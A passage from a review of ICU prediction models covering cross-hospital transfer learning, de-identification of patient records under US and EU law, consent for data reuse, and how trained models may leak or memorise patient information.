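For a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns in the series, an outside model became less useful as more local training data became available. An unchanged eICU model reached an AUROC of 0.689 on HiRID. A network trained from scratch on 5% of HiRID's training data, about 1,200 stays, reached only 0.567, but it overtook the eICU model with half the data (0.699) and reached 0.748 with all of it.

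Fine-tuning, the usual method in earlier work, consistently underperformed. With the smallest amounts of local data, retraining and fusion beat it by up to 14%. A likely reason is that the frozen layers were fitted to one hospital's measurements, and the final layers could only reweight their outputs.

Some of domain adaptation's advantage over plain fusion may come from giving local patients more weight. For domain adaptation, the researchers repeated the smaller hospital's records within each pass through the data until they matched the larger hospital's in number. Plain fusion apparently had no such balancing, so a small hospital's patients remained a small minority. Running the same training with λ set to zero would separate the effect of balancing from that of domain adaptation itself.

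The results for more than 32,000 local stays all come from tests with HiRID as the source, because HiRID is too small to supply that many local stays. In these tests, adding about 24,000 Swiss training stays gave little benefit for a large American database, but a much larger outside collection might still help. Small differences between strategies also mean little, because HiRID's test set has only 170 stays with sepsis, which gives a single AUROC a standard error of about 0.02. Tranchellini and colleagues suggest domain adaptation even for a hospital with about 1,000 cases, but retraining ranked higher at that size in their own results.

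### Where a few local examples were enough

Two other studies got good results from very little labelled data. In *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model*, Guo, Fries and colleagues (2023) took a model trained to predict the next event in the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients and tested it on eight outcomes in MIMIC-IV and at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. They froze the model and fitted a logistic regression to its internal vectors for each outcome.

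| Mean AUROC over eight outcomes | Toronto | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees trained on all local labels | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford model, frozen | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford model after more pretraining on local records | 0.901 | 0.848 |

The frozen model's lead over boosted trees was within the range expected by chance, but after extra pretraining on local data, its lead was outside that range. With the extra pretraining, 128 labelled examples were enough for the model to match boosted trees trained on all the local labels.

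The method used far more local data than the 128 examples. The extra pretraining used unlabelled records from up to 1.6 million Toronto patients. Half of the 128 examples were also positive where possible. Only 0.6% of the Toronto inpatients died, so a similar hospital would need about 11,000 admissions to find 64 deaths. Guo and colleagues also tuned the logistic regressions on the full validation set, which contained many more labelled patients.

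*PULSE-ICU* (Jang, Yoon and Lee, 2025) pretrained a transformer on 57,726 MIMIC-IV stays by hiding events and training it to reconstruct them, then trained it on 18 outcomes and tested it on other databases. With no local training, its average AUROC was about 0.65. With 1% of HiRID's labels, at most about 315 stays, it rose to between 0.81 and 0.86. With 30% of the local data, the model beat the same network trained from scratch on all the local data at every site except eICU, which has enough patients for pretraining to matter less.

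These results seem to contradict those of Tranchellini and colleagues because the researchers mean different things by fine-tuning. Jang and colleagues updated the whole network. Tranchellini and colleagues call this retraining, and they also found that it works well with few local stays. Guo and colleagues trained only a final layer on the labels, but their extra pretraining had already adjusted all the other layers to local records.

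Jagd and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model both ways, and updating every layer beat updating only the final one in all nine comparisons across databases and sample sizes. With 9,000 MIMIC-IV stays, the AUPRC for death was 0.388 after updating every layer, 0.384 after training from scratch and 0.322 after updating only the final layer. On MIMIC-III, however, updating only the final layer beat training from scratch (0.401 against 0.371). The model for that test had the most pretraining data, some of it from the same hospital.

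The outside model's original training task also matters. Tranchellini's networks were trained to predict only sepsis in one database, so training did not favor keeping information in their frozen layers that did not help with that task. The Stanford model was trained to predict every kind of event. PULSE-ICU was trained on hidden events and many outcomes, but its external tests covered death, length of stay and organ failure, not the onset of sepsis, which is harder to predict.

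A pretrained model does not always beat one trained locally. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) found that training from scratch at the new site gave the best results and that fine-tuning closed only part of the gap.

### Moving to sparser recordings

Devadiga and colleagues isolated one cause of lost accuracy, the recording interval. They trained a transformer to restore hidden values in five-minute medians of four vital signs, computed from SafeICU's 15-second readings from 984 children's stays. They then tested it, without retraining, on medians over 10, 15, 30 and 60 minutes.

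The model correctly restored 58% of hidden hourly heart-rate values, compared with 53% for a model trained on hourly data. One reason may be that the same stays contain 12 times as many five-minute values as hourly ones. Predictions of shock eight hours ahead, made from the model's internal vectors, had an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.88 at intervals from 10 to 60 minutes.

The shock result is weaker evidence than it looks because the shock label is a ratio of two of the model's own inputs, heart rate and blood pressure. A child whose ratio is already close to the limit is more likely to cross it, so the model may mostly be extending a trend. Comparing the model with a prediction based on the current ratio alone would show how much the transformer adds.

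The sparse data were also cleaner than a real hourly chart. An hourly median summarises up to 240 monitor readings, whereas a nurse may write down only one. Devadiga and colleagues also filled gaps with a smoothing method that uses both earlier and later readings, but a bedside system would not yet have the later ones. The test therefore covers the interval between values but not how staff chart them.

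The evidence on adults is less clear. Devadiga and colleagues report that the model trained on children restored 87% of hidden values in adults at five minutes and 67% at 60 minutes. The supplement gives the same figures for a model trained on adults, so either the two models performed almost identically or the results were mixed up. For shock in adults, the researchers used a model trained on adults, so that test does not show that a model trained on children works on adults.

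### Describing patients in words

Another approach is to change the description of the patient and keep the predictor the same. *Can We Generate Portable Representations for Clinical Time Series Data Using LLMs?* (Ji, Sun et al., ICLR 2026) models its descriptions on the notes doctors hand over at the end of a shift. A language model writes a short summary of 48 hours of measurements, and a second model converts the summary into a vector. An ordinary predictor, trained at one hospital, takes the vector as its input.

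The researchers trained predictors on HiRID or MIMIC-IV and tested them at a third hospital system, called PPICU:

| AUROC for death at PPICU | Trained on HiRID | Trained on MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly grids | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TimesFM, a general time-series model | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Measurements written into a fixed text template | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language-model summaries | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The summaries did best, but most of the loss in performance remained, since a predictor trained on summaries at PPICU itself reached 0.890. The fixed template predicted death almost as well as the summaries, which suggests that the gain for this outcome comes from putting the data into words rather than from summarising. Summaries helped more with length of stay, cutting the average error by about a third compared with the template.

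The grids' score of 0.50 is no better than guessing, and it probably exaggerates the advantage of text. The three databases had 60, 64 and 75 variables, so the inputs may not have lined up. In other studies, models moved between harmonised grids lost accuracy but stayed above chance.

Fine-tuning the predictor on 16 PPICU patients brought it close, in several tests, to the accuracy of a model trained on 36,019 local samples, which is the most useful result for a small hospital. The method adds cost and delay because a language model has to reprocess a patient's record for each updated prediction. A hospital could run the language model itself to avoid sending records to an outside company. MedGemma, a medical model suited to this, did nearly as well as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

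### Choosing by the amount of local data

A hospital with no local data for training has to rely on the outside model, so it should look for one trained at many different sites. Londschien and colleagues tested a training method, anchor regression, that makes such a model more consistent. It minimises

sum of squared errors + (γ − 1) × sum over databases of n × (mean error)²

where n is the number of observations in a database. With γ at 1 this is ordinary regression. A higher γ penalises a model that predicts too high at one hospital and too low at another, even if the errors cancel out overall. The method improved accuracy at new sites, mainly at those least like the training hospitals. The hospital still needs some patients with known outcomes to test the model before using it.

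With a few hundred of its own patients, the new hospital can recalibrate the model by fitting a shift and a scale to the predicted risks. This corrects risks that are too high or too low overall but leaves the ranking of patients unchanged. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann tried it at hospital 73 in eICU, the hospital with few deaths in Shen's study. The recalibrated outside model had an AUROC of 0.849, while a local model started at 0.614 and had reached 0.796 after 2,400 patients.

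If the new hospital has a few thousand local stays, updating every layer of a pretrained model is the best-supported choice. If it also has many unlabelled records, it can first continue the pretraining on them. Domain adaptation is worth trying when the source hospital can share its patient records. More outside data can also help at this stage. According to Londschien and colleagues, Burger's team found that quadrupling the outside data improved accuracy about as much as doubling the local data.

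A hospital with tens of thousands of stays should train its own model and compare it with an adapted one on the same held-out patients. Londschien and colleagues expect outside data to stop helping once a hospital has enough of its own, but that amount varies widely. Local models caught up at roughly 3,000 examples in Burkhart's study, while the adapted ICareFM still beat models trained on more than 60,000 stays in Stuttgart. The number of outcome events matters more than the number of stays. For example, 8,000 stays would include about 400 cases of sepsis at the rate in Tranchellini's study, but only 16 cases of severely low sodium at the rate in Burkhart's. A hospital with that many stays might train its own sepsis model and adapt an outside model for low sodium.

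## De-identification and the reuse of records without consent

Pooling records, adapting a model to a second hospital and testing it there all depend on hospitals letting outside researchers see patient data. Most hospitals rely on **de-identification** rather than asking each patient for permission. De-identification means removing or altering details that could identify the patient. American and European law both relax their rules for de-identified records, but they differ on how much a hospital has to remove and on whether patients can refuse.

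### One record before and after

Suppose Hugo Marsh, who is 93, spends five days in a Boston ICU in March 2016. The table compares his record in the hospital's system with the copy that researchers see.

| | Hospital's record | Research copy |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Hugo Marsh | (blank) |
| Telephone number | 617-555-0142 | (blank) |
| Patient number | 4482913 | 10738264 |
| ZIP code | 02139 | 021 |
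| Age | 93 | 90 or older |
| Admission | 9 March 2016, 14:00 | 6 May 2150, 14:00 |
| Lactate of 4.0 | 9 March 2016, 16:00 | 6 May 2150, 16:00 |
| Discharge | 14 March 2016, 11:00 | 11 May 2150, 11:00 |
| Nurse's note | Mr Marsh, retired harbour pilot. Daughter Clare visited. | Mr ___, retired harbour pilot. Daughter ___ visited. |

Johnson and colleagues assigned new, random patient and admission numbers in MIMIC-IV, because someone might be able to work out an original number from one calculated from it.

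Dates need more care, since a model needs the time between events. The software picks a random offset for each patient, here 49,000 days, and adds it to every date in the patient's record. Hugo's lactate result still comes two hours after his admission, but the copy no longer shows when he really arrived. An offset in whole weeks also preserves the day of the week. In the Hangzhou children's database, Zeng and colleagues moved dates 50 to 100 years into the future but preserved the time of day, the day of the week and the approximate season. They also withheld the ethnicity of children from small minorities.

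Hospitals that prepare their own archives take similar steps. *Lifting Hospital Electronic Health Record Data Treasures* (Maletzky, Böck and colleagues, 2022) describes removing names, replacing identifiers and shifting each patient's timestamps in the records of more than 150,000 patients in Linz, Austria.

The copy gives Hugo's age as "90 or older" because few people live that long. Moffatt and Leshin (2024), in *Best Practices in Evolving Privacy Frameworks for Patient Age Data*, argue that this limit is out of date. The US census counted 1.02 million people aged 90 or over in 1990 and 1.87 million in 2010. Even the group aged 92 or over in 2010 was larger than the 1990 group aged 90 or over, and they recommend raising the limit by at least two years. Both work for Datavant, a health-data company, so they have an interest in looser rules. They also point out that comparing releases can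 reveal an age above any such limit. If one release lists a patient as 89 and another release five years later lists the same patient as 90 or older, the patient must be 94.

Free text is the hardest part of a record to de-identify, because names can appear anywhere in a sentence. Johnson and colleagues ran two programs over MIMIC-IV's notes and put three underscores in place of anything that either one flagged. Such programs vary widely in how many names they find. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test on PhysioNet's nursing notes in which dictionary tools found 97% of the names, while a neural network trained on a different collection of notes found 39%.

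A program that removes 97% of names would still leave 300 in a collection that had 10,000. The real number could be higher, because developers score these programs against notes that people have marked up by hand, and people miss names too. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards Both Miss* (2026) reports that a language model with instructions written for one institution found identifiers that both the programs and the human annotators had missed. Some database creators avoid the problem by withholding notes. AmsterdamUMCdb and HiRID leave out almost all free text, and PIC has only a list of symptoms that software extracted from the notes.

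### What shifted dates cost researchers

Shifted dates make it harder to test whether a model will work on future patients. The obvious test is to train on patients who arrived before a certain day and test on those who arrived after it. MIMIC-IV doesn't allow an exact split by date because it links each patient's shifted dates to the real calendar only through a three-year period. Researchers would learn that Hugo's 2150 stands for some year from 2014 to 2016. If he came back in 2152, that stay took place between 2016 and 2018, so it could fall on either side of a split at the end of 2016.

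Each patient also has a different date offset, so researchers can't tell which patients were in the unit at the same time. That rules out studying how crowding affects care or how an infection spreads from bed to bed. The offsets also make it hard to measure the effect of a change made on a known date, such as a new sepsis protocol.

### Two routes under American law

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) restricts what American hospitals can do with identifiable health information. These restrictions no longer apply once a hospital has de-identified the data. HHS, the US health department, describes two ways to do this in its guidance.

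**Safe Harbor** requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, medical record numbers, device serial numbers, full-face photographs, dates more precise than a year and places smaller than a state. The hospital can keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. HHS gives the example of a patient whose occupation is recorded as former president of the state university. Occupation is not one of the 18 identifiers, but if the hospital knows that the port had only one harbour pilot in Hugo's time, it must delete his occupation too.

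**Expert determination** requires someone with statistical expertise to determine that the risk of a recipient identifying anyone is "very small" and to document the analysis. HHS sets no numerical limit for this risk and requires no particular degree of the expert. The expert can allow details that Safe Harbor forbids, such as exact dates, if the overall risk is still very small. Some experts put an end date on their certificates because new public data or faster computers could raise the risk. *Continuous and early prediction of future moderate and severe Acute Kidney Injury* reports that the creators of eICU used an outside company, Privacert, to certify their database under HIPAA.

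HHS acknowledges that some risk remains with either method. Even so, a hospital can legally give de-identified data to anyone, with or without a contract.

### Hiding patients in groups

To measure how exposed a patient is, experts look at quasi-identifiers. These are details such as age, sex and ZIP code, which do not name anyone but which outsiders may know. A dataset has **k-anonymity** if every patient shares the same combination of quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 others. HHS illustrates this with four patients:

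| Original | 2-anonymous version | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 15, male, 00000 | under 30, 0000* | diabetes |
| 21, female, 00001 | under 30, 0000* | influenza |
| 36, male, 10000 | over 30, 1000* | broken arm |
| 91, female, 10001 | over 30, 1000* | acid reflux |

An attacker who knows that a 21-year-old woman from ZIP code 00001 is in the data now finds two candidates instead of one.

This protection fails if everyone in a group has the same diagnosis. If both patients under 30 had diabetes, the attacker would learn the woman's diagnosis without knowing which record was hers. **l-diversity** addresses this by requiring at least l different values of the sensitive detail in every group. It is stricter than k-anonymity but rarely used, which the privacy blog *Ted is writing things* attributes to the loss of useful detail and the lack of any official guidance on choosing l.

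The creators of AmsterdamUMCdb used both measures and went further than Safe Harbor. They imagined three attackers, all of whom know a patient's sex, age, date of admission and whether the patient survived. The two researchers also know height and weight, and the insurer knows the number of ICU admissions. For each attacker, the team calculated

risk = chance of identifying the patient × chance of having the data × chance of trying

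| Imagined attacker | Identifying | Having the data | Trying | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher who happens to know a patient | 4.7% | 100% | 20% | 1% |
| Researcher who sets out to identify someone | 50% | 100% | 10% | 5% |
| Insurance company | 0.9% | 27% | 10% | 0.02% |

A researcher who sets out to identify someone would choose the patient who is easiest to identify. That patient shares a profile with one other person, so the chance of picking the right record is 50%. The other two attackers want a particular person, so the team used the average chance of picking the right record for them. The 20% is the chance that a researcher knows someone in the database, assuming that the researcher knows 150 people in a country where 20,109 of 13.7 million adults are in it.

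The team deleted the records of 60 patients and removed the height, weight or diagnosis of 415 more to bring the highest re-identification risk down to 5%. Safe Harbor alone would have left a risk of 14%, and a determined researcher could have identified 12,153 patients, more than half of the database. *A guide to sharing open healthcare data* (de Kok, Armengol de la Hoz and colleagues, 2023) reports that HiRID's creators also used k-anonymity and put ages, heights and weights into broad groups, but without an outside audit.

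The Amsterdam figures depend heavily on a guess about how many researchers would try to re-identify patients. If the determined researcher is certain to try, the 5% estimate rises to 50%. The calculation also assumes that attackers know none of the patient's measurements. An ICU record contains so many values that knowing a few of them exactly could be enough to single out almost any patient. Few outsiders have those values, but a former hospital employee might.

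### Narrowing a cohort to one person

Matching a de-identified record to a name is called linkage. According to HHS, it requires a record that stands out, an outside source that has names, and some way to connect the two. Suppose a local newspaper reports that Hugo Marsh, 93, went home in 2016 after five days in intensive care with a broken hip. A reader with access to a database of 60,000 patients could use the story like this:

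| Fact from the newspaper | Share who match | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | | 60,000 |
| Male | 55% | 33,000 |
| Aged 90 or older | 4% | 1,320 |
| Admitted between 2014 and 2016 | 20% | 264 |
| Broken hip | 5% | 13 |
| Stayed five days | 8% | 1 |

The shares are invented, and the calculation treats the facts as independent. But Safe Harbor permits every detail in the table. Once the reader has found the record, they can see everything else in it, including any diagnosis of HIV or alcohol dependence.

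The match is certain only if the reader knows that Hugo is in the database. *Assessing and Minimizing Re-identification Risk in Research Data* (Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, 2019) shows how much this matters. Suppose three people in an insurer's records have the same age, sex and accident date. If the outside source covers exactly the same people, an attacker has a 1 in 3 chance of matching a record correctly. If the source covers a whole state and the insurer covers a fifth of the residents, about 15 people fit, and the chance falls to 1 in 15. A database like MIMIC-IV offers less of this protection, because it includes nearly every adult the hospital treated in intensive care, and a neighbour may well know which hospital Hugo went to.

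Simon and colleagues also point out that the least sensitive details usually create the most risk, because outsiders are most likely to have them already. Age and sex appear in many public records, whereas Hugo's lactate of 4.0 is useless to someone who hasn't seen his hospital file.

### How often attacks succeed

Estimates of re-identification risk range from near zero to more than 50%, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about the attacker. HHS cites estimates that the combination of year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code is unique for about 0.04% of US residents, while the combination of full date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for over 50%. To identify someone with a unique combination, an attacker would still need a source that links those details to a name.

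El Emam, Jabbouri and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluating Common De-Identification Heuristics for Personal Health Information*, tried to build such sources for Ontario. They could not cover the whole population, which they attribute partly to Canadian privacy laws, but they could cover the province's doctors and lawyers, whose professional bodies publish membership lists. They then simulated attacks on 1% samples of each profession, and counted the risk as low if a unique match had at most a 1% chance of being correct. The combination of region, sex and year of birth was low-risk in more than half of the tests for both professions. More precise details were often not low-risk, so a patient whose profession publishes its members' names is easier to find than most.

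*A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (2011) found that attackers identified 34% of records on average, but most of the datasets did not meet any recognised standard of de-identification. The only attack on health data that met such a standard identified 0.013% of the records. This result is reassuring about Safe Harbor, but it comes from a single test, and attackers in 2011 had far less personal information to search online than they would now.

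Wan, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2015), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Analyzing Re-Identification Risk*, argue that most research on such attacks measures what is possible and ignores what is likely. In their model, an attacker tries to identify a record only if

chance of success × gain > cost

Wan and colleagues assumed that trying to identify the person in a record costs $4, roughly what an online data broker charges. If a name were worth $300 to the attacker, an attempt would be profitable only when the chance of success was above 1.3%. A hospital can remove just enough detail from each record to make an attack unprofitable. In a test on census data, this policy shared almost as much detail as the best policy that allowed some risk, and much more than Safe Harbor. They also found little evidence that anyone had carried out such attacks except to demonstrate them.

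This reasoning works well for criminals who want to sell data in bulk. It works less well for a journalist, a former spouse or a curious colleague, who wants one person's records and may not care about the cost. Anyone who succeeds has good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of known attacks is weak evidence that none have happened. Costs can also fall. If automated searches cut the cost of an attempt from $4 to 4 cents, it would pay at a success rate of just 0.013%.

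Controlled access reduces the risk from people like these, because a user who has given a real name and signed a contract has something to lose. It protects less against theft or a user who copies the files and passes them on.

### PhysioNet's conditions

MIMIC, eICU and HiRID are all on PhysioNet, which controls who can download them. According to the MIMIC website, a researcher who wants the data has to take a course on research with human subjects, apply for approval as a credentialed user and sign a data-use agreement. Each person who uses the data has to do this. According to PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?*, a professor can't share the files with a class, and members of a research team can't share them with each other.

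Users who sign PhysioNet's *Credentialed Health Data Use Agreement 1.5.0* promise not to try to identify any patient or institution and to keep the files secure. If they find a detail that might identify someone, such as a name the de-identification software missed, they must report its location. PhysioNet's *Credentialed Health Data License 1.5.0* limits use to lawful scientific research. PhysioNet cannot monitor what people do with files on their own computers, so these rules depend largely on users' honesty.

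Commercial language models created a new problem, because a researcher who pastes a record into a chatbot sends that record to the company running the chatbot. In April 2023, PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* said that the data use agreement prohibited sending data to ChatGPT or through OpenAI's API. It suggested services such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI instead, provided that researchers opted out of human review of their data.

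PhysioNet's current rule, *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (September 2025), strongly recommends running models locally. Researchers may use a cloud service only if they verify that the company will not store the data, train on it or let employees read it. PhysioNet does not endorse any provider and warns that even a promise of "zero data retention" may not be enough, because the company may still log or cache data internally.

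The rule makes it harder to compare commercial models on these databases and favors open models such as MedGemma, which a hospital can run itself. Even when run locally, a model trained on the records can reveal facts about patients.

### Consent in the United States

An ethics board, called an institutional review board in the US, normally requires researchers to get patients' consent. The Common Rule, the US federal rules on human research, lets the board waive this if the study poses minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead without the waiver and does not harm patients' rights or welfare. Intensive care fits these conditions well because many patients are unconscious, some die, and a database covering a decade includes thousands of people the hospital could no longer reach.

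The review board at Beth Israel Deaconess waived consent for MIMIC-IV. The review board in Hangzhou did the same for PIC because the project did not affect anyone's care and its creators had de-identified the records.

These waivers cover the construction of the database, when staff still handle names and dates. The Common Rule applies when a researcher interacts with a living person or obtains identifiable private information about one. Researchers who download and analyse the finished, de-identified records do neither, so their work is not research on human subjects under the rule.

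Researchers differ in how they describe the approval and consent needed to reuse de-identified records. *Continuous and early prediction of future moderate and severe Acute Kidney Injury* treats the use of its de-identified databases as outside human-subjects research and needing no approval. *Association between early post-insertion arterial oxygen tension and documented acute upper-body deep venous thrombosis*, a MIMIC-IV study, relies on the Boston board's original approval. *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records* also used MIMIC-IV, but its researchers asked the board at Rutgers University, which ruled the study exempt and waived consent.

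The last approach is useful even when the law doesn't require it, because a board outside the research team has to consider whether the study could harm a group. Removing names protects individuals from exposure, but research on de-identified records can still harm a group, for example by making a condition or a minority look more dangerous than it is.

### Consent in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous data. It has no equivalent of the Safe Harbor checklist, and instead treats data as anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by any means "reasonably likely" to be used, given the cost, time and technology involved. An internal team and an outside team examined AmsterdamUMCdb and concluded that it met this test.

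A record with a code in place of the name is pseudonymised if someone still holds the key that links the code to the patient. De Kok and colleagues treat all such records as personal data. The EU's Court of Justice took a narrower view in September 2025, ruling in a dispute between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board that pseudonymised data might not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. The organisation with the key still has to follow the GDPR.

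Hospitals need a legal basis to anonymize records, because the records are personal data until then. One option is consent, and another is an exemption for scientific research. The Amsterdam team used the exemption because it could not realistically ask more than 20,000 people for consent, but it left out patients who had already opted out, as Dutch law requires. The HiRID team gave every patient or their representative the chance to refuse. In Italy, the Margherita Tre team collected consent, as national regulations required.

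de Kok and colleagues compare ways of sharing ICU data under the GDPR:

| Approach | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable pseudonymised data, with consent | Easy to use and update | Consent is slow and almost impossible to get afterwards |
| Downloadable pseudonymised data, without consent | Easy to use and update | Needs another legal basis and tighter oversight |
| Downloadable anonymous data, without consent | Outside the GDPR after release | Creators have to rebuild it to add new variables |
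| Pseudonymised data on a secure server, without consent | Users can't take copies, and the host can monitor them | Harder to set up and use |

They prefer the secure server. It addresses the weakness in PhysioNet's system, since the host can see a suspicious search and stop it. It could also solve the problem of shifted dates, because a host that controls every search can risk keeping more detail.

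The European Health Data Space, a regulation in force since March 2025, takes this approach across the EU. Its rules on research are due to apply to most health data from March 2029. A researcher or company will apply to a national body for a permit, work on a secure server and take away only anonymous results. Permits can cover training and testing AI systems, but not marketing or decisions about insurance premiums. Hospitals will have to supply the data when the national body grants a permit.

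EU patients will be able to opt out at any time, without giving a reason, and change their minds later. Member states can allow exceptions for certain research in the public interest. HIPAA gives American patients no such choice, so a hospital can share their de-identified records even if they object. The European system also shifts power away from hospitals, which can currently refuse to share data for reasons that have little to do with privacy, such as a fear that outsiders will find evidence of poor care.

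### Arguments about asking patients

Supporters of reuse without consent say that patients in the database have what ethicists call a duty of easy rescue, because they lose almost nothing while future patients may gain a lot. A presentation on AmsterdamUMCdb at DANS adds that intensive-care doctors learn from every patient they treat, and concludes that solidarity in healthcare should extend to data. On this view, patients have a reason to contribute their data because their own treatment relies on what doctors learned from earlier patients.

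Solidarity is a good reason for patients to contribute their records, but it doesn't justify reusing those records without telling patients. People can't act out of solidarity if they don't know that anyone has used their records. De Kok and colleagues accept this and recommend that hospitals tell patients that researchers may reuse their data.

Bias is a stronger argument against asking for explicit consent. El Emam and colleagues cite studies in which people who refuse or can't be reached differ from those who agree. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ICU patients die, 80% of the survivors agree to share their data, and relatives agree for 40% of those who died. The database then holds 720 survivors and 40 deaths. Its death rate is 5.3% instead of 10%, so a model trained on it would underestimate the risk of death by nearly half. The model would also have only 40 deaths to learn from instead of 100.

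An opt-out avoids most of this damage, because patients who do nothing stay in. Patients could refuse to be included in HiRID, which still has 33,905 admissions. Bias could return if many patients opted out, especially if most of them came from groups already rare in the data. A hospital can check for this by comparing the age, sex and death rate of the patients who stay in with those of the whole unit.

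Opponents of reuse without consent say that patients should control what happens to their records even if nobody ever identifies them. A patient might object to helping a company build a product, or to research that could influence who gets a bed. De-identification does not address these objections, because they concern how the records are used rather than the risk of exposure. An opt-out does, provided that patients know about it before their records are shared. Once researchers have downloaded anonymous files, the hospital can no longer find and withdraw one patient's record.

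The objection is stronger when someone profits from the records. Hospitals may see their data as a source of income, and some American record-software companies have lobbied against data sharing on privacy grounds while building businesses on the same data. The usual reply is that hospitals rarely turn a research model into a product without a company's help, so banning companies would keep useful tools from patients. This justifies giving companies access under the same conditions as everyone else, but not exclusive deals, in which patients supply the data and other researchers can't check the results.

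Surveys suggest that most people support reuse for research. The Dutch Patient Federation polled more than 7,000 patients, and over 97% were comfortable with sharing their data for medical research that would help future patients. Only 1% refused because they feared inadequate protection. News of AmsterdamUMCdb's launch reached millions of people, and one person asked the hospital to remove their data.

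The Dutch poll asked about sharing data for a good cause, the question most likely to get a yes, and people who answer a patient organisation's survey may be more sympathetic to sharing than others. Support is lower when companies are involved. In a 2016 Ipsos MORI survey in Britain for the Wellcome Trust, 61% of respondents would rather give commercial organisations access to health data than lose the benefits of their research, while 25% would rather the research did not take place.

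The public can also lose trust quickly. More than a million people in England opted out of sharing their health data in one month in 2021, after the government announced a plan to collect family doctors' records in a central database. Many felt the government had not told them enough about the plan. A hospital that tells ICU patients or their families about research use, and lets them easily refuse before it releases any data, would probably lose few records and have a better answer if a journalist asked why it had shared them.

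## What a trained model can reveal about patients

If a hospital releases a model trained on its patient records, people who query the model may learn something about those patients, even if the records never leave the hospital's servers. They don't need the de-identified records that a linkage attack requires. The main concern is **memorisation**, in which a model retains facts about particular training patients rather than general clinical patterns.

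### Three kinds of leak

Suppose a hospital's training data include the record of Hugo Marsh, the retired harbour pilot, and that Hugo has hepatitis C. An attacker could try to find out:

- **Membership:** whether Hugo's record is in the training data.
- **A hidden attribute:** whether Hugo has hepatitis C, using other facts about him as the prompt.
- **Part of the record:** what happened to Hugo, by entering the start of his record and letting the model continue it.

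Membership in the training data matters most when the data cover a narrow group. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model that uses blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Everyone in its training data has cancer, so membership reveals that a person has the disease. Similarly, if a model's training data come from one hospital's ICU, membership reveals that a person was critically ill and which hospital treated them.

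Membership attacks work because models are often slightly more confident about records from their training data. The attacker needs at least part of Hugo's record and some reference models that resemble the target. If models trained with Hugo's record usually give his true outcome a probability of 90%, and models trained without it give 70%, then 88% from the target suggests his record was in its training data. Older attacks needed more than 100 reference models, but a newer one needs only one or two.

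De-identifying the training data does not prevent an attacker from inferring which records were in it. *De-identification is not enough* (2024) describes an attack on a model that assigned diagnosis codes to de-identified clinical notes. The attack distinguished training notes from other notes with an AUROC of 0.79. Notes are long and distinctive, which may make them easier to attack than coded events and measurements.

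### Inference and memory

It is hard to test whether a model has memorised a patient's hidden attributes, because a good medical model also infers such attributes from the rest of the record. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 36-year-old with tuberculosis. If the prompt mentions weight loss and a cough, the model ought to suggest tuberculosis. If it mentions only high blood pressure and knee pain, there is no medical reason to suggest tuberculosis, and a model that does may have memorised that patient's diagnosis.

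Researchers separate memory from inference by running the same test on held-out patients. Suppose a model predicts hepatitis C for 30 of 100 training patients who have it and for 28 of 100 held-out patients who have it. The held-out patients' records were not used in training, so the model must have inferred their diagnosis from the prompt. Only the difference of 2 percentage points could come from memory, and with so few patients it could easily be chance.

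Inference can still harm Hugo. An insurer with part of his record could use a good model to guess that he has hepatitis C, and would not care where the guess came from. But the guess would be just as good if the hospital had left Hugo out of the training data, so protecting that data would not prevent this harm.

### Six tests on EHRMamba2

Tonekaboni and colleagues designed six tests that require only query access to a model and applied them to EHRMamba2, a generative event model trained on MIMIC-IV.

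In the most important test, the researchers looked for infectious diseases, substance abuse and mental health conditions that carry a stigma. They gave the model either a patient's demographic details or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the record, after removing any code directly related to the condition. They then generated many continuations and flagged the patient if more than 30% contained the sensitive diagnosis.

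| | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, demographics only | 0.548 | 0.622 | 0.604 |
| Patients flagged, demographics only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC, 50 codes | 0.742 | 0.751 | 0.724 |
| Patients flagged, 50 codes | 23 | 162 | 202 |
| Share of these flags that were correct | 41% | 58% | 72% |
| Share of affected patients flagged | 2% | 8% | 11% |

An attacker who knows only a patient's age and sex would learn almost nothing from the model. With 50 codes from the patient's record, the attacker could sometimes learn more, but the model flagged few of the patients who had a sensitive diagnosis.

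Much of the AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75 is probably ordinary inference, but these results do not show how much, because they include no matching scores for held-out patients. One flagged patient had a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, which a doctor might also suspect. In a less obvious case, 31% of continuations for a 48-year-old with a history of falls included alcohol abuse. Tonekaboni and colleagues count this as a failure because the prompt contained no clear sign of drinking, but falls are a common result of drinking, and 31% is barely over the threshold.

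To investigate such cases, they changed only the patient's age in the prompt. If the prediction disappears after a small change in age, the model may be relying on one person's record. In the two examples they describe in detail, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the prediction persisted at similar ages, which suggests a general pattern. The test is not conclusive, because risks can differ between ages for medical reasons.

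The other four tests also found little clear memorisation:

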